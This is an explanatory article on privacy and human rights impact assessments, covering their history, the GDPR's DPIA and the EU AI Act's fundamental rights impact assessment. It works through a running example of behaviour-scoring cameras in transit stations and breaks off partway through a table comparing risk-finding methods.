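# Human rights and privacy impact assessments of data-driven technologies

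## What the two assessments are and where they come from

A privacy impact assessment (PIA) and a human rights impact assessment (HRIA) are procedures for finding out whom a project could harm and what the organisation behind it should change, ideally before the project starts. Both are modelled on the environmental impact assessment, which the United States began requiring for major projects in 1970. Public bodies and companies now use them on databases, camera networks, social media platforms and AI systems, and European Union law has made versions of them mandatory.

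Suppose a transit authority puts software on 200 station cameras to flag "suspicious" behaviour to guards. About 50,000 passengers pass the cameras each day, and most do not know that a program is analysing how they move. A guard who receives an alert may ignore it, question a passenger or search a bag.

### Definitions

A PIA is a procedure for identifying and reducing the harm that a system could do to the people whose information it handles. In the stations, the people running one would ask what the software extracts from the video, who sees the alerts, how long the authority keeps them, and whether more guards on the platforms would do the same job with less intrusion. Clarke (2009), in *Privacy impact assessment*, understands privacy to cover a person's body, behaviour and communications as well as their data, so the feeling of being watched on a platform counts even if the authority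 stores nothing. One step of a PIA, the privacy risk assessment, is to list what could go wrong and rate it. Some organisations do only that step.

An HRIA is a procedure for identifying, rating and addressing the effects of a project, product or policy on all internationally recognised human rights. In *Guidance on Human Rights Impact Assessment of Digital Activities*, written for the Danish Institute for Human Rights, Kernell and Veiberg (2020) use as the minimum standard the International Bill of Human Rights (the Universal Declaration of 1948 and the two UN covenants that followed it) and the core labour conventions of the International Labour Organization. They warn that narrowing the assessment to privacy or discrimination at the outset creates blind spots. Assessors of the station cameras would therefore ask about people on their way to a demonstration, a man whose disability makes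 him pace, and a homeless woman who stops sheltering in the station because guards keep approaching her. She is a rights-holder, a person whose rights the project could affect, whether or not she uses the technology or appears in its data.

Companies usually encounter the HRIA as part of human rights due diligence, their continuing work to find, prevent and account for their effects on human rights across the whole business. An HRIA has a fixed scope, such as one product in one country, and assesses effects at one point in time. Kernell and Veiberg warn that managers may regard the human rights work as finished once the HRIA report is complete.

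Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a form of PIA, for high-risk processing of personal data. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must carry out the DPIA. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which examines effects on the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Act distinguishes deployers from providers, which develop a system and place it on the market.

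| | Privacy impact assessment | Human rights impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interests | Mainly the people whose information the system handles | All rights-holders, including people who never use the system, with most attention to vulnerable groups |
| Standard | Data protection law and privacy principles; in fuller versions, public expectations too | All internationally recognised human rights |
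| Who carries it out | The organisation responsible for the system | Often outside consultants whom the company commissions |
| Whether law requires it | Yes in many places, including the EU (as a DPIA) and US federal agencies | Rarely under that name; some countries require due diligence, and the AI Act will require FRIAs |
| Usual output | A report on risks and safeguards, often unpublished | A report with recommendations, an action plan and sometimes a public summary |

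### How an assessment differs from an audit

An auditor checks an existing system against a set standard, such as a statute, a contract or the organisation's own policy. If the transit authority has promised to delete footage after 30 days, an auditor can find out whether it does. The cameras could pass that audit even if nobody had asked whether the guards need behaviour alerts.

Clarke (2008) describes a PIA as "proactive and open-ended". In his later history, he adds that assessors should look for solutions as well as problems, that their work should feed into the design, and that senior managers have to engage with it rather than leave junior staff to tick through a checklist. He also distinguishes a compliance check, which only compares a plan with the law, from a PIA, which compares it with people's needs and aspirations too.

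Timing is a less reliable way to tell HRIAs from audits, since companies have often commissioned HRIAs after trouble had begun. A better test is where the work starts. An auditor looks for departures from a rule, whereas an HRIA team starts with the people affected and looks for harm to them, including harm that no existing rule covers.

### The privacy line

The environmental model had an early weakness. From 1970, US law required an environmental impact statement for major projects, and Clarke recounts how cynical the people living with those projects became about the statements. If the law requires only a document, a developer can write one that glosses over the damage, and an agency that wants the project can give public opposition very little weight. The response was a fuller procedure, the environmental impact assessment, which included publication, public consultation and review, with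 the statement as its final document.

Privacy specialists made the same change of vocabulary, from "statement" to "assessment", some years later. The underlying idea already existed in the 1970s. In 1977 a US commission complained that the Privacy Act of 1974 provided no way to decide whether a set of records should be kept at all. In Canada, a parliamentary committee recommended privacy impact "statements" in 1984, but the Cabinet rejected the formal requirement. The word "assessment" took over in the mid-1990s. In early notes on the subject, Clarke proposed PIAs for major projects by direct analogy with environmental impact statements, and pointed out that the impact assessment profession's own journal had published no article with "privacy" in its title in six years.

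Privacy commissioners, chiefly in Canada, New Zealand and Australia, did most of the work of developing privacy impact assessments (PIAs). In June 1998, Ontario made a completed PIA a condition of Cabinet approval for government computer projects. People with a background in environmental management designed Alberta's PIA process for public health agencies under a 1999 law. In 2000, public complaints forced a Canadian federal department to dismantle a large labour force database at a cost of millions of dollars. The scandal prompted federal action, and the Treasury Board published PIA guidelines two years later.

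In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service had PIA guidance as early as 1996, and the E-Government Act of 2002 required federal agencies to carry out PIAs on new systems that handle identifiable information about the public. Clarke calls these PIAs "in name only" because, in his view, the agencies were filling in legal checklists. He favours the broad kind of PIA and his account ends in 2008, so his verdict cannot settle what American practice looks like now. He makes the same complaint about British Columbia, which he otherwise credits. The province made PIAs compulsory in 2002 and had gathered about 150 summaries by the end of 2007, but he writes that those assessments did little more than check compliance with the provincial Act. Both cases suggest that making PIAs compulsory does not guarantee broad ones.

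Europe adopted the PIA through regulation. The EU's 1995 data protection directive required member states to identify risky kinds of processing and check them before they began. Some 17 countries wrote this procedure into law, in very uneven ways. The GDPR, which has applied across the EU since 2018, made the controller responsible for this work instead of the state. A DPIA must contain at least a description of the processing, an assessment of its necessity and proportionality (whether a less intrusive means would do, and whether the benefit justifies the intrusion), an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and the measures planned against those risks. If the controller cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the supervisory authority, the public regulator that enforces data protection law. It does not have to publish the DPIA. Kernell and Veiberg also point out that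 a DPIA covers only an organisation's data processing. On that view, how a guard treats the passenger he has stopped is at the edge of the assessment or outside it.

### The human rights line

The HRIA is about as old as the modern PIA. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) traces the concept to a 1994 article that proposed an HRIA for health policies. HRIAs spread after 2011, when the UN Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. John Ruggie, the UN Secretary-General's special representative on the subject, had led the development of the principles since 2005.

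Principles 17 to 21 set out due diligence. Under Principle 17, a company should look for harm that it causes or contributes to, and for harm that business partners cause in connection with its products. It should keep looking because risks change. Under Principle 18, it should assess actual and potential impacts, drawing on human rights expertise and consulting the groups that may suffer them. Principles 19 to 21 cover acting on the findings, tracking whether the action works, and reporting on it publicly. The United Nations commentary allows a company to include the assessment in other risk procedures, provided that the assessment takes all internationally recognised rights as its reference point and covers more than risks to the company itself.

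These principles are not binding law, and they do not require an HRIA as such. Some legislatures have since made due diligence compulsory; Privacy International cites a 2017 French law on multinationals and a 2021 German law on supply chains. Principles 17 to 21 concern businesses, so they would apply to a company that sells software to a public transit authority, but not directly to the authority itself. Kernell and Veiberg extend their HRIA advice to public bodies that buy and use digital systems, so in practice the authority would also be covered if it chose to follow that advice.

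Early practitioners built their methods for mines, factories and other projects with a physical footprint. Digital cases came later, and Kernell and Veiberg describe three of the first that companies made public, without vouching for the quality of any of them:

- Between October 2015 and May 2016 the telecoms company Telia commissioned HRIAs of its subsidiaries in six countries, among them Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. It had already announced that it meant to sell them. The consultants held about 50 interviews.
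- Facebook's HRIA of its platform in Sri Lanka took place in 2018. It involved about two weeks in the country and interviews with around thirty civil society organisations and other experts. Facebook staff ran the focus groups with users while the assessors accompanied them, and the company published an executive summary in 2020.
- In 2019 Google published a summary of an HRIA of a tool that lets media companies find celebrities in their footage. Google had commissioned it to inform the tool's development.

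Only the Google assessment clearly fits the ideal of assessing impacts before building. Telia was already leaving the region, and Facebook was already operating in a country that its own consultant ranked among the most critical for rights abuses on the platform.

### Why the FRIA draws on both

The AI Act of 2024 brought the two lines together. The European Commission's original proposal contained no fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA); the European Parliament secured it in the negotiations. The name differs from "human rights impact assessment" mainly because the EU uses the term "fundamental rights" where the UN uses "human rights", and the two lists of rights largely overlap. Lasek-Markey and Hogan list the six things a deployer must cover: how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups of people the use is likely to affect, what specific harms they face,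 how humans will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints.

*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) explains how the FRIA combines features of the DPIA and the HRIA. Like a DPIA, a FRIA is a legal obligation that an organisation must meet before it uses the system, and it must revisit the result when circumstances change. Like an HRIA, it covers every right that the system might affect. The HRIA alone would have been a poor template because companies have mostly used it in response to crises and are free to decide which recommendations to adopt. It also developed around industrial sites that affect many rights in one place, whereas an AI product is typically sold in many places and affects a few rights in each. Mantelero makes a partial exception for "smart city" projects, and the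 station cameras look much closer to that exception because they are fixed in one city's transport network.

During the drafting, some argued that the FRIA was superfluous because Article 35 of the GDPR already refers to people's "rights and freedoms" in general. The wording gives that argument some support, but Mantelero replies that in practice, assessors who work through data protection categories end up justifying their conclusions in those categories, and that the DPIAs he has studied barely address other rights. For example, if guards repeatedly stop a passenger because the software misreads his gait, a DPIA team might well record a problem of inaccurate data, whereas a FRIA team has to treat it as possible discrimination and apply the relevant case law.

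The two assessments still overlap enough that the Act lets a deployer combine them. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, does this in a single 64-page document, with separate tests for whether an organisation needs each one. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) adapts the FRIA method for use beyond Article 27, in the ethics review of EU-funded research.

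It is uncertain how much force the legal duty will have. Lasek-Markey and Hogan observe that the Act's article on penalties does not cover Article 27, so a deployer that skips its FRIA faces no explicit sanction under the Act. The duty also does not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. On 16 November 2026 the Commission released a draft questionnaire for deployers to fill in, with comments due by 15 January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

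## When an assessment is required and how its scope is set

Screening is the short first step in which an organisation decides whether a project needs a full assessment. It depends on a good description of the project. The combined template from DPD en xarxa, for instance, has the organisation describe the data, the processing, the AI system and everyone involved before deciding whether it needs a DPIA, a FRIA or both.

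The transit authority would screen its own project, which is a weak point. The new software changes the risk because it analyses how every passenger moves, but a manager who describes the project as an upgrade to existing station cameras may conclude that little has changed.

### Screening for a DPIA

The GDPR's general trigger for a DPIA is high risk, and Article 35(3) names three cases that always meet it:

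- systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, if someone then bases decisions on it that have legal effects or similarly significant ones;
- large-scale processing of data on criminal convictions or of "special categories" of data, such as health, religion or biometric data used to identify someone;
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area.

The station cameras clearly meet the monitoring case, so the authority needs a DPIA. The evaluation case may apply too. Its wording does not require the decision to be automatic, so a guard's decision to search a bag after an alert could count. The special categories case is the weakest fit because the software does not try to identify anyone.

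For many projects, it is harder to tell whether the risk is high. In 2017 the EU's data protection regulators, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, published guidelines with nine criteria for recognising high risk. As a rule of thumb, a project that meets two of them needs a DPIA.

| Criterion | Do the station cameras meet it? |
|---|---|
| Evaluating or scoring people | Yes: the software rates behaviour as suspicious or not |
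| Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Arguably: a guard decides, but on the strength of an alert |
| Systematic monitoring | Yes |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | Arguably: a gait can reveal a disability |
| Large scale | Yes: 50,000 passengers a day |
| Matching or combining datasets | No, unless the authority links the video to travel cards |
| Vulnerable people | Yes: children and homeless people, among others |
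| Innovative use of technology | Yes |
| Preventing people from exercising a right or using a service | Arguably: guards may turn a passenger away |

The cameras clearly meet five criteria and arguably three more. The regulators give a similar example of motorway cameras that single out cars and read their number plates. They concluded that this system probably needed a DPIA, even though it met only two criteria, systematic monitoring and innovative technology.

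Meeting one criterion can be enough to require a DPIA, and a controller that meets two may still decide against one if it documents its reasons. The guidelines set no number for "large scale". The criteria also overlap, since a camera network in a public place will nearly always film many people, some of them children. Meeting many criteria therefore means that the authority needs a DPIA, but the number met is a poor measure of how serious the risk is.

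In each country, the regulator also has to list the kinds of processing for which controllers must do a DPIA, and it may list exempt kinds too. A public body does not need to do its own DPIA if a statute regulates the specific processing and lawmakers assessed its impact when they passed the statute, unless national law requires a new one.

In November 2025, the European Commission separately proposed amending the GDPR to replace the national lists with EU-wide ones and introduce a common DPIA template. The proposal is not yet law. The EU's data protection bodies gave a joint opinion on 11 February 2026, and the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament come next. The Commission had proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data, but the Council wants to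 keep the existing one, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Article 35 applies only to personal data, so a narrower definition would give a supplier that received only the outlines of moving figures a better argument that it did not have to carry out a DPIA.

### Which deployers must carry out a FRIA

Article 27 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses in areas such as biometrics, employment and policing. Whether the station software is on that list depends on what its provider designed it to do. The list includes emotion recognition systems, which the Act defines to include software that infers a person's intentions from biometric data. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that "biometric data" here includes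 behavioural characteristics and, unlike in the GDPR, need not identify anyone. Software that reads posture and gait to guess who is about to steal would therefore probably qualify as emotion recognition, but software that only reports a person lying on the tracks would not, because it infers no emotion or intention.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned AI practices discuss a similar case, a shop that uses cameras to spot customers who may be about to commit a robbery. The guidelines allow this if the shop has safeguards and does not track its employees, because the AI Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons. Guards and cleaners walk through the same stations as passengers, so the authority would have to settle whether this ban applies to its system before it began a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

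A provider can also take a listed system out of the high-risk class if it judges that the system poses no significant risk, for example because the system only does preparatory work for a human decision. A vendor might say this of software that only alerts a guard. But the exception does not cover systems that profile people, as this software arguably does. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, wants authorities to apply the exception narrowly and monitor how providers use it. The exception also affects deployers, who no longer have to carry out a FRIA once a system leaves the high-risk class, however they use it.

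Article 27 covers two groups of deployers. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must carry out a FRIA for any high-risk system on the list, with one exemption. Any deployer must also do so if it uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The transit authority is in the first group, as would be a private company that ran the stations for it. A shopping centre could install the same software without a FRIA, but it would still need a DPIA.

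The authority could not rely on the Act's exemption for critical infrastructure, which covers safety components in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Railways are not on that list, and software for spotting suspicious passengers is not a road safety component.

For the stations, the six required parts of a FRIA would be roughly these:

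1. the process in which the authority will use the software, including who receives alerts and what guards may do about them;
2. how long and how often it will run, for instance all day or only during large events;
3. the groups of people it is likely to affect in these stations, such as commuters, teenagers and people who shelter there;
4. the specific harms those groups risk, taking into account the information that the provider must supply about the system;
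5. how people will oversee it, in line with the provider's instructions, such as a rule that a guard watches the clip before approaching anyone;
6. what the authority will do if the harms occur, including its internal governance and its handling of complaints.

The two assessments complement each other because the DPIA's test of necessity and proportionality requires the authority to show that it needs the software at all, and none of these parts does.

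After the assessment, the deployer must report the results and submit the completed template to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products under the Act. Article 27 does not require the deployer to wait for approval. The duty to assess applies to the first use of a system, and the deployer must update the information if it goes out of date. In "similar cases" the deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. The Act does not define the phrase, and a busy authority will be tempted to read it broadly.

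### The 2026 amendment

The European Parliament approved changes to the AI Act in June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), has been in force since 27 July 2026. Many websites still show the 2024 text, which is now wrong on two points relevant to this section.

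The start date is now 2 December 2027. Legislators said they delayed it because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

The link between the FRIA and the DPIA has also changed. Under the old wording, the FRIA "shall complement" a DPIA that already met some of the same obligations. The new Article 27(4) lets the deployer cross-reference the DPIA or copy in the relevant parts. The authority could describe its cameras once and refer to that description in both documents. Critics fear that this will narrow FRIAs to data protection.

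The Act will generally apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The relevant date is when the provider first sold the model, so later copies of an unchanged design are treated the same way. It appears that a transit authority that chose an established product could therefore run it for more than two years without a FRIA. This gives vendors a reason to launch before December 2027 and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

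The amendment did little for enforcement, since the Act's list of finable breaches still omits Article 27. Member states must set penalties for any infringement of the Act, so national law may penalise breaches of Article 27. By contrast, a controller that skips a required DPIA risks a GDPR fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, although each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

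The AI Office, the Commission department that oversees parts of the Act, has not yet issued its final FRIA template. The November draft came with an explanatory notice on who must do a FRIA and when, and the Commission invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December to test the draft on one of their own systems. The final version will be compulsory. Until it is issued, public bodies can use unofficial guides such as *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which divides the work into five phases. The guide is by the Danish Institute for Human Rights and ECNL, a European organisation that works on the law affecting civil society.

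### Choosing what an HRIA covers

HRIAs have no comparable threshold, and outside the few countries with due diligence laws a company can decline to commission one. The published HRIAs are therefore a selective sample, drawn from products and countries that companies were willing to have examined. One advantage is that a company can start an assessment while a product is still an idea, without waiting for a legal trigger.

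A company must also decide what to assess, which in practice means choosing between a product, a country, a customer and a use. The UN commentary on due diligence says that a company with many business partners cannot examine all of them equally, and recommends starting where the risk to people is greatest, whether because of a client's circumstances or the product itself.

Google's assessment of its celebrity recognition tool covered a product. If the vendor of the station software assessed its product too, its assessors could examine the training footage, the error rates for disabled people and the threshold for an alert. Any correction would reach every buyer. But because the vendor does not employ the guards, it would learn little about what happens to a passenger after an alert.

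An assessment of a whole country, such as Facebook's in Sri Lanka, covers the local law, politics and history of violence. But if headquarters designed the product for every market, a general design fault can look like a local problem, and the company may fix it only in that country.

Vendors of sensitive technology sometimes assess the customer instead. They look at the buyer's identity, its human rights record, and its legal powers. This can stop a sale to an abusive police force, but it is less likely to catch a harmful use planned by a buyer with a good record. A vendor that checks buyers one at a time may also never consider the combined effect of all its sales.

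A FRIA assesses one deployer's use of a system for one purpose in one setting. Only an assessment this specific would identify that homeless people spend the night in a particular station. However, it misses effects beyond that use. If the transit authority, the shopping centre and the football ground each install software that analyses behaviour, each could reasonably find that its own intrusion is modest, even though a resident who visits all three is under analysis for most of a Saturday.

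The regulators' 2017 guidelines let a railway operator cover video surveillance in all its stations with a single DPIA. This is sensible for questions that have the same answer at every station, such as who can watch the footage. It works badly for a station where people sleep, because a network-wide assessment can miss problems particular to that station. The operator could do one assessment for the whole network and add a short supplement for each station that differs from the rest. It would still need the vendor's assessment of the product, because it cannot see how the software was trained to recognise suspicious behaviour.

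### Duties outside the EU

Since 1 January 2026, regulations from California's privacy agency have required businesses to carry out risk assessments. The regulations don't cover a public transit authority, because it isn't a business. A business must complete an assessment before it sells personal information, processes sensitive information, or uses automated technology to make significant decisions about matters such as jobs, loans or housing. If the processing began before 2026, the business has until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment.

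California's list has no equivalent of the GDPR's trigger for monitoring public places. An earlier draft covered profiling in publicly accessible places, but the agency dropped that trigger in 2025. The list now covers inferences about people based on their presence in sensitive locations such as clinics, places of worship and shelters, but not railway stations. Training certain technologies, including emotion recognition, also requires an assessment. A private station operator in California might therefore not need an assessment to run the behaviour software, although the company that trained it on footage of Californians did.

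The United Kingdom kept Article 35 when it left the EU, so a British transit authority would need a DPIA for the cameras. It would not need a FRIA, because the AI Act does not apply there. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found the law on AI "patchy and confused" and noted that no single body coordinates the many regulators involved. Its non-binding recommendations call for an AI Bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and risk-based rules for others.

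The committee found that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot the risks. The same criticism applies to the EU's FRIA, because Article 27 makes the deployer responsible for the assessment. The Act requires the provider to supply information about the system, but a transit authority with one data protection officer would have to judge whether that information was good enough.

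## The privacy assessment step by step

The GDPR lists what a DPIA must contain but prescribes no format, as Rijo (2026) points out in *DPIA*, and many national regulators have published their own guidance. On 10 March 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where those regulators meet, adopted a common form. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) is a series of tables for the controller to fill in, and the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) is a guide to the fields.

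The template is still at version 1.0. The EDPB took comments until 9 June, and the decisions it announced after its November plenary did not include a final version. National authorities are due to adopt the final text either as their only template or as a "meta-template" that their own forms must be compatible with.

Controllers do not have to use the EDPB's common DPIA template, and those that do may keep their own method of finding and rating risks, according to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026). The Commission's proposed amendment of the GDPR could make a common template and method compulsory, so the law firm Matheson, in *EDPB adopts common DPIA template*, advises controllers to compare the draft template with their own forms now.

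Other procedures follow a similar order. The international standard ISO/IEC 29134 gives guidelines for running a PIA and structuring the report. *A systematic methodology for privacy impact assessments* (Spiekermann-Hoff and Oetzel, 2014) sets out an earlier academic method with seven steps: describe the system, set privacy targets, decide how much protection each target needs, look for threats to the targets, choose controls, record the remaining risks and write the report. Germany's federal information security office published a version for radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags in 2011.

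### Describing the system

The transit authority begins by stating its purpose, the personal data it will use and whom the data describe. The EDPB then wants an account of the data from collection to deletion, ideally with a diagram. The data-flow map for the stations might contain the following.

| Stage | What happens to the data |
|---|---|
| Collection | 200 cameras film everyone in the stations, including staff. Signs mention the cameras but not the analysis. |
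| Use | The vendor's software reduces each person to a moving outline, follows the outline and scores its behaviour. Above a set score, it sends a 20-second clip to the nearest guard's phone. The guard replies "genuine" or "false alarm". |
| Storage | The authority's server keeps all footage for 30 days, and the outlines, alert clips and guards' replies for a year. |
| Sharing | Police can request footage. The vendor receives the clips that guards marked as false alarms and uses them to improve its product. |
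| Deletion | The server overwrites old files automatically. Nobody has decided when the vendor must delete its copies. |

The project began as an upgrade to existing cameras, but the map includes a new archive of people the software flagged. It also shows that the vendor's collection consists of clips of passengers guards considered innocent. An assessor who read only the sales description would probably have missed both.

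The authority must also list the assets on which the processing depends. The EDPB counts staff, buildings and contracts as assets along with servers and software, so the list should include the guards. The authority can group similar items and leave out small, generic ones. One line could cover most of the 200 cameras, but a camera that faces the entrance of a clinic should have its own line because its footage reveals more about the people in it.

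Deciding where the system ends is harder. Spiekermann-Hoff and Oetzel recommend following the data until the flows stop or the neighbouring systems no longer matter for privacy. In their example, a retailer puts radio tags on its stock. Staff could easily link the tags to the customer loyalty database through product barcodes, so the retailer should include that database in its assessment. By the same reasoning, the authority should include its travel-card records even if it has no plan to use them with the cameras. An alert and a ticket gate each record a time and a place, so staff may be able to match the two and identify the person in a clip.

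### Lawfulness, necessity and proportionality

The next part of the template covers the legal basis, which the controller must give separately for each purpose. The GDPR lists six legal bases. Consent would not work in the stations, since passengers could refuse only by not taking the train, and public authorities cannot rely on "legitimate interests" when they carry out their public tasks. The authority would probably rely on its public task instead, and would have to name the law that assigns it. Improving the vendor's product is a different purpose and needs its own legal basis. If guards add notes about a passenger's illness, the authority will also need one of the special grounds for processing health data.

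For every item of data, the controller then explains why it needs the item, who receives it and how long they keep it. Filling in the form can prompt a change of design. A guard needs a recognisable clip to find the right passenger on a crowded platform, but only for a few minutes. The authority may want to count false alarms for a year, but it doesn't need faces for that, so it could blur the clip once the guard has replied.

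The template also has a field for data quality. CEDPO (2026), a confederation of European associations of data protection officers, told the EDPB that this field needs a clearer explanation and practical examples. In the stations, data quality could mean image sharpness, but the share of alerts that turn out to be wrong would be a more useful measure, with separate figures for passengers with disabilities.

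The controller then turns to the safeguards that the law already requires, such as informing people and securing the files, and marks each one as planned, partially implemented or implemented. The EDPB reserves "implemented" for measures with evidence that they work in the live system, so a privacy notice that nobody has put up yet counts only as planned.

For the necessity test, the EDPB wants evidence that the processing works and evidence on the alternatives the controller considered. A vendor's claim that its software recognised 95% of staged thefts would be weak evidence, because it would not show that the software reduces thefts from passengers. The authority should also compare the software with more guards at night, help buttons, and simpler software that only detects a person on the tracks.

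Much of the assessment depends on how the authority worded its purpose. Almost any measure contributes to "passenger safety", but the authority can test a purpose such as "reducing pickpocketing at the four stations with the most reported thefts". This narrower purpose also raises the question of why the software should run at the other stations.

The controller assesses proportionality only if the processing passes the necessity test. The EDPB's template places the harm that the planned system would cause before both tests. CEDPO objects that some users will find it odd to describe impacts before analysing necessity. But this order makes sense for proportionality, since the authority cannot weigh the benefits against harms it has not yet listed.

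### Harm by design and harm from failure

The template has separate tables for two kinds of risk. Section 3.1 covers risks that exist "even if everything works exactly as designed", and Section 4.1.a covers risks from faults, accidents, misuse and attacks. In each table the controller describes the threat, how it could happen, where it comes from and what it would do to people.

The software scores pacing as suspicious, so a guard receives an alert most mornings about the man whose disability makes him pace. He has to explain himself in front of other commuters, and eventually he stops taking the train. This harm belongs in section 3.1 because it comes from the vendor's definition of suspicious behaviour, and nobody has broken into the system or broken a rule. The same goes for the homeless woman who no longer shelters in the station, and for passengers who avoid waving their arms or lingering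 because they know software is monitoring them.

Section 4.1.a would include a guard who films his screen and sends the clip to friends, a stolen phone containing alerts, a technician who sets the alert score too low after an update, and a server fault that destroys the footage a passenger needs for a complaint.

False alarms are harder to place. Suppose the vendor promises at most one for every 10,000 passengers. With 50,000 passengers a day, guards could receive alerts about five innocent people daily even when the software works as promised. Those five belong in section 3.1, because the authority accepted them when it bought the product. If the number rises to 50 after a faulty update, the extra 45 belong in section 4.1.a. CEDPO warned the EDPB that this distinction may not be clear to many users and that business teams may see the two tables as redundant.

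Putting a risk in the wrong table does little damage, since both kinds go into the same list for rating. The danger is that the controller leaves out harm by design or chooses the wrong remedy for it. Encryption and access controls protect passengers from the guard with the clip and from the phone thief, but they don't protect the man who paces, because the people who harm him are authorised to see the alert.

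Assessors with a background in information security are prone to this omission. One of the best-known PIA methods, *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)* (2015) by the French supervisory authority CNIL, helps to explain why. It adapts a risk method from France's national cybersecurity agency and defines a privacy risk as a scenario in which a "risk source", such as an employee bribed by a competitor, exploits a weakness in something that holds or handles personal data and causes a "feared event" that affects people. The feared events are illegitimate access to data, unwanted modification of data and the disappearance of data. CNIL's 2018 lists of typical threats use the same three headings, and the EDPB requires controllers to consider at least these three in section 4.1.a.

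The case of the man who paces does not fit the scheme, because the right people have seen the clip, the recording is accurate and nothing has gone missing. There is also no likelihood to rate, since CNIL bases likelihood mainly on how weak the equipment is and how capable the risk source is of exploiting it. With the same focus on security, CNIL suggests that the chief information security officer, whose usual job is to prevent breaches, identify the risk sources and threats.

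The other half of CNIL's method addresses design through "non-negotiable" legal principles that apply however small the risk, such as having a legitimate purpose and using as little data as possible. This half is weak because a controller can meet each principle with a written justification. The authority may have a lawful purpose, and the outlines may be the minimum the software needs to score behaviour, so both answers are satisfactory on paper even though the man still gets questioned in the morning.

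Spiekermann-Hoff and Oetzel are more optimistic about legal principles. They compared EU data protection rules with the American legal scholar Daniel Solove's long list of privacy threats, and concluded that companies that took the rules seriously would address every threat on it. If they are right, a thorough compliance check would catch harm by design too. But this depends largely on how seriously companies take the rules, because the controller itself judges what is necessary.

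Spiekermann-Hoff and Oetzel's own research also gives a reason for doubt. People they consulted about radio tags feared losing control to automated objects in the home, a fear the law did not cover. They therefore recommend that stakeholders challenge and extend the list of privacy targets. One target they added, because most legal frameworks lacked it, is that people must be able to dispute a machine's conclusions. In the stations, being able to do so would help the man who paces more than any security measure would.

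### Three ways of finding risks

The EDPB lets assessors choose their method, so they could fill in the risk tables with CNIL's feared events or with a different catalogue. Two common alternatives come from NIST, the US standards agency, and from researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university.

NIST's approach starts from what the system does with data. *Privacy Engineering and Risk Management* contains the underlying risk model, which NIST turned into four worksheets on the organisation's objectives, the system's design (with a data map), the priority of the risks and the choice of controls. The central idea is the "problematic data action", which the NIST glossary entry *Problematic Data Action* defines as "a data action that could cause an adverse effect for individuals". An action can be problematic even when the organisation intends it and nobody there objects. NIST's Privacy Framework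 gives the example of smart electricity meters, which can make people feel watched at home while working as intended.

The assessor compares each operation on the data map with NIST's catalogue of problematic data actions. In the stations, following every outline could be surveillance, which NIST describes as monitoring out of proportion to the purpose. Sending clips to the vendor could be appropriation, meaning a use beyond what people expect. Repeated alerts about one recognisable man could be stigmatisation. If the authority refuses to let passengers see the alerts about them, it imposes an unwarranted restriction.

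The KU Leuven catalogue is called LINDDUN, after its seven types of threat:

- linking records about a person or group;
- identifying a person;
- non-repudiation, where people can no longer deny something they did;
- detecting that a record about a person exists;
- data disclosure;
- unawareness, where people do not know what happens to their data;
- non-compliance with law or good practice.

Assessors draw a data-flow diagram and check every part of it against these types, and they need a reason to rule a type out. In *Question 2*, NIST does this for one step of a genomic study, in which a technician receives samples. Sending samples to someone known to work on a particular disease could link the donor to that disease, so the assessors don't rule out linking. They rule out the other types for reasons such as the donor having given informed consent and the workflow needing an identifiable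 sample.

The result would be different for the alert that goes to a guard's phone. Linking applies because the guard may remember yesterday's alert about the same man. Unawareness applies because passengers do not know about the scoring. Detecting is easy to overlook, but it applies because an employer who learned only that the authority held an alert about a job applicant would think less of the applicant. Such threats get little attention in practice. The Open University's course material *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks* notes that most companies think first of data disclosure and non-compliance.

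The methods find different things in the stations:

| Harm | CNIL's feared events | NIST's problematic data actions | LINDDUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guard sends a clip to friends | Yes: illegitimate access | Yes: insecurity | Yes: data disclosure |
| A clock error attaches an alert to the wrong passenger | Yes: unwanted modification | Yes: distortion | Weakly: non-compliance |
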